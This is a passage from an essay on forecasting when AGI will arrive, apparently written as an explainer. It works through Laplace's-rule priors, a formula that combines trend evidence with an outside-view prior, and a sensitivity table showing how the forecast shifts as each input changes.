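The choice of trial can matter even more. Davidson also considered trials based on growth in research effort or computing power, since the field does far more work in a year now than in 1960. Suppose research effort has always grown by 20% a year. All past effort then equals about five times next year's effort, so if we divide past effort into 70 equal trials, next year adds 14 more. Laplace's rule then gives AGI a 16% chance next year, compared with 1.4% when each calendar year is one trial. Counting calendar years only from 2012, when deep learning took off, gives about 6%.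 No fact about AI settles which of these choices is right, so such a prior is a rough starting point at best.

### Combining the inputs

A prior and a trend can go into one forecast if the forecaster asks how likely it is that the trend measures progress towards AGI at all. Let *w* be her probability that it does, and let *B* be the probability from the outside-view prior, which she falls back on if the trend is irrelevant. If the trend is relevant, AGI can come by the gradual route (*g*), or through a jump (*j*) that then leads to parity in every domain (*c*). Her forecast is

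*P* = *w* × [1 − (1 − *g*)(1 − *jc*)] + (1 − *w*) × *B*.

The jump appears only in the first part. Laplace's rule already covers AGI by any route, including a jump, so adding a jump to *B* would count it twice.

For AGI within ten years, the illustrative inputs used earlier in the case for a jump are 60% for the gradual route, 18% for a jump and 75% for parity after a jump. With these inputs, the first part is 65%. With *B* at 12%, from Laplace's rule, and *w* at 50%, the forecast is 39%. The table changes one input at a time.

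| Input changed | From | To | Forecast (was 39%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the trend is relevant (*w*) | 50% | 20% | 23% |
| | 50% | 80% | 55% |
| Gradual route (*g*) | 60% | 30% | 26% |
| | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Outside-view prior (*B*) | 12% | 2.6% | 34% |
| Chance of a jump (*j*) | 18% | 36% | 42% |

The forecast depends most on whether the trend is relevant, which is also the input that benchmark scores least help to estimate. The ranges are a matter of judgement, but the prior would have to rise from 12% to about 44% to change the forecast as much as raising *w* to 80% does. Tadepalli's objection to the November revisions is in effect about *w*. METR's report may justify a higher *g* for people who already think that faster AI research leads to AI that excels at everything, but people who doubt that link have little reason to raise *w*.

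Over a single year, *g* matters most. With *g* at 1%, a 2% chance of a jump and a 25% chance of parity after one, the first part is 1.5%. Laplace's rule gives 1.4%, so *w* makes almost no difference. Raising *g* to 35%, the low end of Lifland and colleagues' range for their own milestone, brings the forecast to 18% with *w* at 50%. A forecaster who accepts everything else in this calculation can give AGI next year a probability anywhere from about 1% to 18%, depending on whether she believes that AI research at one company has sped up enough to produce parity in every other domain.
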